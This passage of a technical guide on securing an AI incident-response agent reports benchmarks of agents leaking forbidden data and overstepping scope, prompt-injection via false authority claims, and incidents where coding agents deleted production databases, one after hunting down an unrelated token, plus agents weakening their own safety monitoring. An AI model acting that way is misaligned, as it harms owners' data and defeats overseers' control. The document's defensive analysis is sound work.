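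On average, the agents included everything required in 68.8% of scenarios and disclosed something forbidden in 67.9%. Twelve of the 15 agents leaked forbidden information in more than half of the scenarios. How often an agent included the required items did not predict how often it leaked. Gemini 3.1 Pro included the required items in 96.6% of scenarios and leaked in 98.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 included them in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8% of scenarios, but it refused 41.9% of the tasks and leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted.

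Two of the three agents that leaked least in attempted tasks also leaked when they worked through a live interface. Claude Opus 4.7 disclosed forbidden items in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced something to send, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 8 of 10. In one run, a user asked Opus to send a contact the remaining items on a to-do list as a status update. Opus sent all 12, including vet and dry cleaner errands.

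These percentages overstate the everyday risk, because Goel and Gurevych used a search program to find scenarios that tempted agents to leak. The study also covered personal applications, not professional settings. Its comparisons between instructions are more useful to the shop. When the researchers told three of the agents to name the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing, leaks in attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of complete answers rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. The checkout agent should have this instruction for everything it writes to people. Leaking in about one attempt in six is still too often for passwords or customer records, so the harness should prevent the agent from seeing them.

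### Changing the flow

Redaction changes the type of information the agent sees. The harness can replace each email address with a stable label such as "customer 17", so the agent can still see that five failures came from the same customer. A label does not guarantee anonymity. Nissenbaum notes that analysts have repeatedly identified people in supposedly anonymous data by matching it with other sources, so the order number and postcode may need masking too.

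Redaction also removes useful material if the software has no information about the task. Goel and Gurevych had a separate model strip sensitive items from three agents' drafts. Leaks fell from 37.7% to 10.2% of scenarios, but the share of complete answers fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. Structured logs are easier to redact because a shop knows which field holds an address and can mask that field before the agent reads the log. Free text, such as delivery notes, has no labeled fields, so the harness should leave it out unless the diagnosis requires it.

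For some questions, the agent needs only a total, not individual records. To rule out a rush of customers, for example, it needs the number of requests per minute but not the requests themselves. The harness can run the query on the shop's own machines and return only the total. A narrow query can still reveal information about one customer, such as a count showing a single order from a particular postcode, so the harness can refuse to answer when fewer than a set number of customers match.

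The harness can replace secrets with references. The configuration dump would then show the database password's name, its version and when it last changed, while the value stays in the shop's secret store. The agent can still see that the version changed at 14:02.

The remaining remedies apply after the agent has read something. A contract can bar the provider from training on the shop's data, require the provider to delete it after a fixed period, and forbid sharing it with others. Running the model on the shop's own machines keeps the data from going to a provider, though the agent can still post what it reads to the wrong place. The shop also needs rules for its own copies, because investigators will want a record of what the agent saw and did, and that record may contain details that redaction was meant to protect. Jenkins and colleagues suggest restricting access to incident records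 by role and setting separate retention rules for routine interactions and for evidence. For example, the shop could keep the agent's queries and commands for a year and the raw log extracts for a month.

### Setting the limits before the agent reads

Someone or something has to choose which of these limits apply to each incident, and outsiders must not be able to influence the choice. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between two language models. The first, a minimiser, sees the user's task and all the user's data, but never messages from outsiders, and selects the data the task requires. The second talks to the outside party and has only the selected data, so an attacker who deceives it can extract nothing else.

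The tests used invented profiles with 26 fields each and tasks such as booking a restaurant table. An ordinary agent built on Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the data it should have withheld, but only 45% when the outside party made up an emergency to justify its question. With the minimiser, the agent protected 97% under the same attack. If the conversation shows that the task legitimately needs more data, the agent has to ask the user.

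It is clear in advance which details an agent needs to book a restaurant, but an incident alert seldom shows which details it will need to respond. A minimiser working from the alert alone would have to include a broad range of information or send an engineer frequent requests. It is better suited to withholding information that is clearly irrelevant from the start, such as customers' names.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, a system built at Google that writes a policy for each task. Conseca gives a language model the request, descriptions of the agent's tools and whatever context the developer trusts, such as usernames and folder names. The model writes rules specifying which tool calls the task permits and with which arguments, and gives a reason for each rule. An ordinary program then mechanically checks every call the agent proposes against these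 rules, so a persuasive sentence in an email cannot change its decision. When the program refuses a call, it returns the reason, and the agent can try something else.

For the checkout incident, the trusted context could be the alert and the shop's list of services. It would exclude log contents, because shoppers can get text into them. The policy might allow log queries for the checkout pods but block reading stored secrets or posting to the status page. Conseca checks calls but not their results, so a permitted log query would still return customers' addresses unless the harness masked them.

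Tsai and Bagdasarian compared four policies on 20 tasks involving files and email, with an agent running Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Policy | Tasks completed, average of five trials | Refused inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes at all | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The test of inappropriate actions used one planted email, which asked the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one in which the user had asked the agent to do what urgent emails requested. The result supports tailoring policies to tasks, but one email and 20 invented tasks cannot show how often the policies are right.

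Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the model writing the policy can make mistakes, and that the checking program will then enforce a bad rule as strictly as a good one. A policy can be no better than the model's understanding of the user's preferences, social norms and the actions the task requires. Because the model sees only trusted context, it also cannot predict actions that depend on untrusted data, as actions in an incident normally do. Their sample policy lets the agent reply to urgent messages from colleagues only if the reply's subject line contains the word "urgent". The agent writes that subject line, so it can satisfy the rule by adding the word to any reply.

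People can read the rules and the reasons for them before the agent starts, but few engineers will do so carefully during an outage. It is safer for the owner to write a few fixed prohibitions, such as a ban on reading secrets, and let the generated policy only restrict access further. A mistake by the model could then block useful work or allow too much within the owner's limits, but it could not lift a prohibition.

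### From disclosure to action

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) extends contextual integrity from what an agent may disclose to what it may do. It treats an action as a flow from whoever requested it, through the agent, to whatever the action affects. Suppose the checkout agent reads in a log that the database team has approved a restart of the orders database.

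| Parameter | Question about an action | The log line |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who originated the request? | Unknown, since many parties can write to the log |
| Recipient | Who or what receives the result? | The orders database |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | Customers with open orders |
| Information type | What action does the request involve? | A restart |
| Transmission principle | Under whose authority? | The database team's, if the claim is true |

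Many defences against prompt injection look for instructions hidden in data and make the agent ignore them. This line is a claim that may be true, not an instruction, and an agent that ignores all such claims will also ignore genuine approvals.

Agents misjudge authority even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In 100 of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's scenarios, a colleague's email asked the agent to do a permitted internal task, such as creating a ticket, and to send an outsider a message that nobody had approved. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the instructions added that external communication needed sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. The owner should state such boundaries explicitly, because an agent may take permission to fix the checkout as permission to tell a supplier about it.

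A history of legitimate requests also helps an agent infer its limits. In another 300 scenarios, a user delegated one kind of task and the agent then received a request outside it. Without a history, the three models tested carried out 29.9% to 36.2% of these out-of-scope requests. After a series of legitimate requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 7.0% of them, but Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 still carried out about 24%.

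### The impossibility argument

From this account of action, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. The argument has four premises:

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts about its context, such as who asked for it and who approved it.
2. An attacker can make a false claim that, if it were true, would make the action appropriate.
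3. With the evidence it has, the agent cannot distinguish the false claim from a true one.
4. The agent's decision depends only on what it observes, so it is equally likely to act in both cases.

They add that an attacker who cannot falsify such facts may still distort the agent's judgement of what is legitimate. For example, an email might urge the assistant to confirm a meeting on the grounds that an important client has been waiting since Monday. Confirming serves the user if the client really has been waiting, but the same appeal is an attack if the claim is false.

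A short proof makes the trade-off exact. Let w⁺ be the state of the world in which the database team approved the restart, and w⁻ the state in which an attacker invented the approval. The agent observes the same thing in both and acts with probability p. Then

P(act in w⁻) + P(refuse in w⁺) = p + (1 − p) = 1.

At least one of the two errors therefore has a probability of one half or more. An agent that acts on 30% of such claims carries out 30% of the attacks and blocks 70% of the genuine requests. The sum does not measure how much harm each error does. If a wrongful restart would lose orders but a wrongful refusal would only delay the repair by ten minutes, the owner can set p to zero and accept the delays.

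The first premise is the theory itself, and the fourth holds for any decision procedure. The second is realistic wherever outsiders can write text that the agent reads. That leaves the third premise, which fails if the agent can check the claim in a source the attacker cannot write to. Suppose the harness looks up approvals in the shop's change-management system, where only authenticated staff can record them. The lookup finds an approval in w⁺ but not in w⁻, so the agent's observations now differ, and it can act in w⁺ and refuse in w⁻.

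Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that a trusted verifier removes the ambiguity, and that their theorem does not prove that indistinguishable cases exist in every deployment. They still expect such cases to become more common as agents gain autonomy, because attackers can invent endless contexts and each check covers only some of them.

The argument therefore fails for authority that the harness can verify outside the text. This is easier in operations work than in email, because cloud platforms already authenticate callers and many companies record approvals for changes. The owner can set a rule that nothing the agent reads in a log, ticket or message confers authority. An engineer who types "go ahead" in a ticket will then have to record the approval properly, which takes a little time. The record must also name the exact action and target, or an approval to restart one pod could be used to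 restart the database.

Verifying that someone had the authority to approve an action does not show that the action is wise. For example, a shopper could enter text that looks like a database corruption error, leading the agent to propose restoring a backup. If an engineer trusted the agent's summary and approved the restore, the approval would pass verification, but the shop would lose the orders placed since the backup. Before proposing such a step, the agent should have to confirm the fault using a source that outsiders cannot write to, such as the database's own integrity check.

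## Trace what the agent could reach and destroy

An agent can be told that nothing in a log confers authority, but its credentials still determine what happens if it breaks that rule or makes a mistake. The owner therefore also needs to work out the agent's effective authority, including what it can do through tool servers. These are programs that run tools for the agent, often with their own credentials.

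### Repeat until nothing new appears

The owner can compute effective authority in four steps:

1. List the permissions of every identity the agent uses. In Kubernetes, the command "kubectl auth can-i --list" prints them for one identity.
2. Add every credential the agent could read in a file, an environment variable, a log or a configuration record, along with everything that credential allows.
3. Add the roles the agent can assume, the pipelines it can trigger, and the sub-agents and tool servers it can instruct, along with everything they can do.
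4. Return to step 2 with the larger set, and stop when a full round adds nothing.

In symbols, let A₀ be the direct permissions and gain(A) everything that a holder of A can obtain in one more step. Then

A_{n+1} = A_n ∪ gain(A_n),

and the effective authority is the first A_n for which A_{n+1} = A_n. The process has to end, because the set never shrinks and a system has a finite number of permissions.

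An agent with read-only access to the checkout service could still be able to delete the shop's orders, its most valuable data. Suppose that a year ago an engineer printed the deployment pipeline's token to a log while debugging. The pipeline installs new versions of the software and can also run migrations, which are scripts that change the database's tables. The trace starts with the agent's permission to read logs. The first round adds the token, the second adds the pipeline, and the third adds a migration that deletes the orders table.

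An agent can use a credential it finds only if one of its tools can send requests with that credential and the network allows them. An agent limited to a few fixed queries can't use the pipeline token, although it could still copy the token into a chat message. An agent with a command line usually can use it. If the owner is unsure, it's safer to assume the agent can use the credential.

Security researchers already run this kind of calculation on cloud permissions. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *TAC*, reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations and found five ways for one identity to gain permissions from another. They recorded these as 219 templates, each listing two entity types and the operations that can pass permissions between them.

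| Way of gaining permissions | Example | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Attach a broader policy to oneself | 15 |
| Delegation | Have a deployment service give a program a new role | 149 |
| Inheritance | Join a group that has the permission | 6 |
| Code execution | Replace the code of a program that has the permission | 42 |
| Credential takeover | Create an access key for another user | 7 |

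Their software applies the permission rules repeatedly until the result stops changing. They illustrate it with a simplified version of the 2019 Capital One breach, which exposed more than 100 million customer records. In this version, the attacker controlled a server whose role could not read the stored files but could assume a second role that could read them.

The four existing detectors that Hu and colleagues examined did not fully cover any of the five categories, so a clean scan is weak evidence that no such path exists. Their own tool uses the cloud provider's permission settings, which contain no record of a token in a log. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* acknowledges a similar gap in its own proposal, where the component that issues credentials can measure only the authority it has issued and misses credentials inside tools, tokens kept by tool servers, and confused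 deputies. The owner therefore has to check roles and also search files and logs for secrets.

### How read access becomes write access

The most common way for an agent to gain access beyond what it was given is to read a credential. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that permission to list secrets also reveals their contents, because the response includes them. Terraform, a tool that builds cloud infrastructure from written descriptions, keeps a record of what it has built. KodeKloud's *Least Privilege for AI Agents, Securing kubectl, Terraform, and Cloud CLIs* notes that this record routinely holds database passwords and private keys in plain text. Programs on a cloud machine can often fetch the credentials for the machine's role from a local network address, so an agent that can reach that address can use that role's permissions.

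Some permissions that look read-only allow more than reading. In Kubernetes, "get" normally lets its holder view a resource, but "get" on the nodes/proxy resource lets its holder run commands in every pod on a machine, and these commands bypass the audit log. An owner who approves every "get" permission because it sounds harmless could give a diagnostic agent control of the cluster.

### Rate what each operation could do

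Once the trace is complete, the owner rates each operation by the resources it affects, whether anyone can reverse it, how long recovery would take and whether it would also destroy the backups. The table shows these ratings for some operations on the checkout service. The recovery times are illustrative, and the owner should replace them with times from a practice restore.

| Operation | Resources affected | Reversible? | Recovery time | Do backups share its fate? |
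|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a pod | One of 12 pods | Yes | About a minute | No |
| Scale the checkout to zero | All sales | Yes | Minutes, once someone notices | No |
| Delete the orders table | All orders | Only from a backup | Hours, without orders placed since the backup | No, if they are stored elsewhere |
| Delete the database's disk | All orders | Only from a surviving copy | Hours or days | Yes, if they are on the same disk |
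| Send customer records to an outsider | Every customer in them | No | None possible | Backups don't help |

An operation can be more destructive than its name suggests. Some Terraform changes replace a resource, which means deleting the old one and creating a new one. KodeKloud points out that replacing a database amounts to deleting it. The same article says that a copy of the data doesn't count as a backup if the agent's credential can delete it.

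Rating each operation on its own also misses the damage from repeating it. An agent that removes 12 pods, one at a time, shuts down the checkout. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse with further actions based on it.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) addresses this with a cumulative budget. Each resource r has a damage score, blast(r), between 0 and 1. For the i-th agent in a chain of delegation, p_i, the maximum blast radius is

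BR_max(p_i) = R(S(p_i)) ∩ { r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(p_i) − β_consumed(p_i) }.

Here R(S(p_i)) is the set of resources in the agent's scope, β_max is its budget and β_consumed is the amount already used. Suppose the checkout agent has a budget of 0.3, a pod scores 0.05 and the orders database scores 0.8. The agent cannot act on the database even if it is in scope. After five pod restarts the agent has 0.05 left, enough for one more.

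The same model limits each sub-agent to a scope within its parent's and a remaining budget no larger than its parent's, so BR_max(p_i) ⊆ BR_max(p_{i−1}). An attacker who takes over a sub-agent can do no more damage than the parent could have done. This guarantee holds only if software narrows authority at every handover, and Surapani and colleagues say agent systems often lack such software. In their example, a sub-agent asked to summarise documents should not inherit its parent's permission to write. The guarantee also covers only assigned scope, so it does not account for a token found in a file.

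### The PocketOS deletion

The best-documented case of an agent using such a token occurred on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car-rental businesses. The founder, Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, before he knew whether he would get the data back. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database.

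The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, a test copy of the service, it found that a credential did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files. To do so, it searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services, but it also allowed every other operation in Railway's API, including deleting volumes. The agent sent one request, and Railway deleted the production volume. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

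When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model composes such an explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what led to the action. If the explanation is accurate, the agent was wrong about what it could affect. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agents, mentions work that measures risk by the authority an agent perceives it has, a measure that would have rated this deletion as harmless.

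Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they appeared to be deleted along with the data. The newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that Crane announced the data's recovery that Sunday. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said Railway restored the data within about 30 minutes of Cooper getting involved. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still did not know whether the data could be recovered.

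The two companies disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that the deletion destroyed them, citing Railway's documentation. Abdelwahab wrote that it made them "look unavailable" in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The recovery shows that at least one usable copy survived. PocketOS could not see or restore that copy, so the company had no basis for counting on it.

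They also disagree about the token. Crane said Railway offered no way to limit one. Abdelwahab said users could restrict a token to one workspace or one project, but Railway's process for creating tokens had not made that choice obvious. The token types he lists differ in where they work, and he mentions none that permits only changes to web addresses. A token restricted to the production project might therefore still have let the agent delete that project's volume.

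Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the older interface the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the delay to that interface and to backup deletions. An agent with the same token could still take the database offline, but the rating changes from a possible permanent loss to an outage that the customer can reverse.

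Two rounds of tracing would have exposed the danger. The agent could read the project's files, one of which held a token that allowed it to delete the production volume and the backups in it. The agent also had instructions not to guess or run destructive git commands, but such instructions don't belong in the trace because the agent can still do what they forbid.

*An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation treated the live system as safe to delete and erased the network, the services and a database with years of course data. Like other owners, Grigorev relied on his provider, AWS, to help restore the data. He later wrote that by letting the agent make and execute the changes from start to finish, he had removed safety checks that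 should have prevented the deletion.

The provider may be able to recover data after one destructive operation but not another. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's help forum, a customer who had deleted tables inside a database asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The reply called the two cases "very different scenarios". Railway keeps a snapshot when someone deletes a volume, but a command inside the database leaves the volume in place. The owner of the checkout service should ask the provider about each destructive operation separately.

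### The Kiro disruption at AWS

The PocketOS agent found a credential that nobody had meant it to use, whereas an agent at AWS appears to have used the permissions of the engineer running it. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that AWS engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper's four sources said that Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate the environment, which interrupted the service for 13 hours. Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval.

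Amazon disputed this account, blaming the interruption on user error and "misconfigured access controls." It said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. The Stack quotes a spokesperson as saying that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving another AI tool, but Amazon denies that it affected AWS.

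If the press account is right, an agent needs its own identity, with fewer permissions than the person who starts it. By Amazon's account, the engineer's role was too broad, so any tool running under it would have had the same access. An owner can make both changes. Narrowing the engineer's role also limits any agent that borrows it, and giving the agent a separate identity protects the system when the engineer's role is too broad. Both accounts are consistent with a role that allowed one person, or one agent, to delete a live environment.

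Amazon added that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. The role did allow any person or tool using it to delete a live environment, but one incident cannot show whether an engineer working by hand would have chosen to do so. Kiro asks for approval by default, but this would not have provided a second opinion if the engineer who started the task also approved it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, although The Stack points out that it did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents.

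The rating also needs a separate column for recovery time. Recreating an environment reverses its deletion, but customers in that region still waited 13 hours in this episode, if the reported figure is right.

### The three checkout grants, traced

The scoped-repair grant allows more than its name suggests. Restarting or rolling back a service in Kubernetes means editing its deployment, the record that specifies which program the pods run and which secrets they receive. KodeKloud's sample role "agent-restart-only" lets an agent "patch" two named deployments. Kubernetes permissions cannot limit a patch to the part that triggers a restart, so the role also lets the agent swap in another program or attach another secret.

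According to the Kubernetes documentation, anyone who can create workloads in a namespace implicitly gains access to its secrets and to the permissions of any service account there. A service account is an identity for programs. Anyone who can edit a deployment gains much the same access, because the cluster then creates new pods to match. The checkout agent could start a pod that receives the orders database password, then use that password to delete orders. The documentation advises treating boundaries within a namespace as weak.

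The table assumes that the old log still contains the pipeline token and that the checkout service's database account can delete orders.

| Grant | What tracing adds | Worst reachable outcome | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The pipeline token, if a tool can send requests with it | A migration deletes the orders table | A backup, without the newest orders |
| Scoped-repair | The same, plus the secrets and service accounts in the checkout namespace | The agent deletes orders with the checkout service's own password | A backup, without the newest orders |
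| Administrator | Credentials for outside services, such as the payment processor | The agent deletes the database and its backups and locks out the staff | Only a copy that no credential in the account can delete |

The first two grants currently have nearly the same worst outcome. The owner can change that by cancelling the leaked token and keeping the Kubernetes credential inside the harness, which would offer the scoped-repair agent only fixed rollback, restart and scaling operations. The read-only agent could then disclose what it reads but change nothing. The scoped-repair agent could still close the checkout or restore an insecure version. An engineer can reverse either in minutes, but an attacker might exploit the insecure version before then. Narrower, short-lived tokens would limit the damage if another one leaked.

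The administrator grant includes the authority to destroy the backups, so the owner can fix far less. An owner who chooses this grant needs to keep a copy of the orders in a separate account and check that nothing the agent can read contains a credential for that account.

An agent's effective authority can also grow without anyone changing its grant. An engineer might print another token to a log, or give the pipeline a broader role for an unrelated project. The owner should repeat the trace on a schedule and whenever the agent gains a tool or the pipeline's permissions change.

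## Estimate how often agents overstep without an attacker

Tracing shows the worst an agent could do, but not how likely that is. Agents sometimes exceed their limits even when nobody is trying to mislead them, so the owner needs an estimate of how often this happens.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score an agent's safety as

1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation],

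where a violation is any broken constraint, such as an unauthorised deletion, and its severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that breaks a constraint in 20% of incidents with a severity of 0.25 scores 0.95. So does an agent that breaks one in 5% of incidents with a severity of 1, although its violations might delete the orders. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability average because an average would hide rare catastrophes. The owner should likewise keep the two numbers apart, taking severity from the trace and frequency from experiments.

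### Mistakes, guesses and misaligned goals

The reason an agent oversteps determines what will stop it from doing so again.

| Reason | Checkout example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake: the agent picks the wrong action or carries it out badly | It restores a version that has the same fault | Better diagnosis, and actions an engineer can undo |
| Guess about scope: nobody stated the limit, and the agent fills the gap | Told to clean up old versions, it deletes the one a rollback needs | Exact targets, and a way to ask |
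| Misaligned pursuit of a goal: the agent meets a limit and works around it to finish the task | After the cluster refuses a rollback, it uses the pipeline token from the log | Removing the authority it could reach |

An agent can be misaligned in this sense without having a hostile goal. The checkout agent may be trying to get payments working, as the owner asked, and still exceed a limit the owner considers more important.

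The record of an incident often fits more than one explanation of why the agent overstepped. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent guessed that the volume belonged to staging, but it had also gone looking for a token after its own credential failed. Even AI developers can struggle to explain why their own agents overstepped. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no "satisfying explanation" yet.

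### Wrong repairs after a correct diagnosis

An agent that finds the fault may still choose the wrong repair. Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, using 302 incidents in a demonstration shop running on Kubernetes. Each method had to name the faulty service and the type of fault, then choose a repair and its target. The researchers counted a repair as valid if it matched one they had listed for that incident.

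Five language models, given relevant material retrieved by software, named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents but chose a valid repair in only 36.8% to 60.3%. Even when a model correctly identified both the service and the fault type, its repair was invalid in 39.5% to 62.0% of cases. A typical error was restarting a service when the fault was in a routing rule or in the system that looks up network addresses.

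These figures measure mistakes and are weak evidence of how often agents overstep. An invalid repair could be the wrong operation, the wrong target or no action at all, and doing nothing only prolongs the outage. Qi and colleagues also gave the true diagnosis to a fixed lookup table that assigns one repair to each type of fault. Its repairs were invalid in 40.1% of cases, about the same as the best model's. A diagnosis like "memory fault in the cart service" omits details the repair depends on, such as which limit to raise.

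Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DBA-Bench*, checked whether repairs were safe as well as effective. They ran eight automated systems on 106 faults in live PostgreSQL databases, for a total of 848 runs. The systems fixed the problem in 19.6% of runs but stayed within the safety constraints while doing so in only 12.4%, which implies that more than a third of the working repairs broke a constraint. The best system passed safely in 17.9% of scenarios, compared with 93.4% for human database administrators, so people who knew the job could usually meet the constraints. The rates do not distinguish unsafe mistakes from deliberate shortcuts.

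### Guesses under vague instructions

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when an instruction leaves something unspecified. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of DevOps tasks (building, releasing and running software). Each family is based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour, and has one correct action, such as rolling back a particular release.

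Within a family, the system and the correct action stay the same and only the wording changes. The wording varies across four levels of clarity about the user's intent, four levels of certainty about the target and two levels of blast radius, which gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 instructions per family and 2,208 in total. For the checkout, the clearest instruction might name the deployment and the version to restore, while a vague instruction might ask the agent to put the old one back. The high-stakes wording places the same operation on a shared or production system, where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it.

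The agents ran in isolated containers and could act without asking for confirmation. A program compared the system before and after each run. It recorded a wrong target if the agent changed something other than the intended object, and excessive scope if the action was broader or more destructive than necessary. Either one counts as an overstep.

| Agent and model | Acted | Acted safely | Overstepped | Oversteps as a share of runs with an action |
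|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% |

In the study, agents crossed a boundary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. Among runs in which the agent acted, the range was 55.8% to 67.8%. The abstract gives the higher range without saying that it covers only those runs, and Fu and colleagues repeat it with the same omission.

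The share of all runs with an overstep estimates how often a task will end in one. The share among only the runs where the agent acted estimates how far to trust a change it decides to make. Claude Code with Haiku and OpenCode with DeepSeek overstepped equally often when they acted, but OpenCode with DeepSeek overstepped more often overall because it acted in 83% of its runs and almost never asked a question first.

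Vague targets caused far more problems than vague intent. The next table pools the five configurations. Its last three columns cover only runs in which the agent acted, and one run can count under both wrong target and excessive scope.

| Instruction | Acted | Safe | Wrong target | Excessive scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target named exactly | 70.9% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target at its vaguest | 59.5% | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
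| Intent stated fully | 72.3% | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Intent at its vaguest | 58.5% | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Low stakes | 65.5% | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| High stakes | 64.0% | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

The last two rows are almost identical. Ji and colleagues attribute this to agents responding to gaps in an instruction but not to how much damage the action could do. If the target is missing, the agent can list the candidates and ask which one the user means. A mention of production signals danger but leaves no missing fact to ask about, so the agent carries on with the action it had already chosen. This explanation fits the pattern, but the study did not test it separately.

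Part of the flat response to higher stakes may be harmless, because an agent with a complete and correct instruction should carry it out regardless of the stakes. A vague instruction is a problem when the stakes are high. Under the high-stakes wording, refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0% of runs, though Claude Code with Haiku asked somewhat more often, in 47.1% of runs instead of 42.0%. The owner should put the limit in the harness rather than expect the word "production" in an alert to make an agent careful.

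The harness also affects whether an uncertain agent asks the user a question. Codex-5.1-mini did so in 31.8% of runs in its developer's harness but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from an explicit tool for asking the user.

Agents had some of the highest rates of overstepping on the tasks closest to the checkout agent's work. They exceeded the necessary scope in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic control, which includes restarting a deployment and rolling back a release, and in 77.2% on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. On the other seven groups of tasks, the rate was between 14.4% and 37.6%. Unlike deleting a branch, changing a routing rule or an alert setting often affects several services. The infrastructure group is small, so its rate is better evidence of a trend than of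 an exact figure.

An incident alert is like a vague instruction in that it names a symptom but not the action to take. In the checkout incident, though, the agent can identify the target from the deployment history, which shows one change at 14:02. In the benchmark's vaguest versions, several objects fit the description and only the user could say which one they meant. The checkout agent's task is therefore less vague than those versions but vaguer than an instruction that names the exact target. It is closer to the exact instruction if the harness requires the agent to cite the change it intends to reverse.

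### Forbidden changes on live applications

Incident-Arena provides evidence from newer models working on running applications. Of the 1,948 trials that failed, Fu and colleagues counted 448 in which the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit. Since any such change fails a trial, this amounts to about 15% of all 3,000 trials. They had a record of the setting for 439:

| What the agent changed | Failures |
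|---|---|
| A setting in a different subsystem from the fault | 261 |
| A neighbouring setting in the right subsystem | 70 |
| The right setting, but beyond its allowed limit | 57 |
| A protected setting of the PostgreSQL server | 51 |

The agents could not see the checks that graded them, so some of these changes were probably guesses about limits that nobody had stated. They could make these changes only because their access was wider than the list of permitted changes. A grant confined to the checkout namespace would stop an agent from changing other subsystems, but the harness has to limit values to stop it from setting the right setting too high. With 12 pods and 200 database connections, the harness could refuse any limit above 16 connections per pod, since 12 × 16 = 192.

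Agents also undid repairs that had worked. In 38 trials, the agent fixed a connection pool and then raised it past its ceiling. After completing the whole reference repair, agents passed 69.6% of trials if they changed nothing more and 53.0% if they made a further change. This gap overstates the harm from further changes, because agents are more likely to keep working when the service has not recovered.

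Models differed widely in how often they overstepped. Forbidden changes accounted for a quarter to a third of the failures of Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1, Grok 4.7, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Terra, but only about a tenth of those of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol. Combined with the pass rates, these shares suggest that GPT-6 Astra made a forbidden change in roughly 4% of all its trials, and Claude Opus 5 in 16% to 21%.

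### Stronger tools than the task needs

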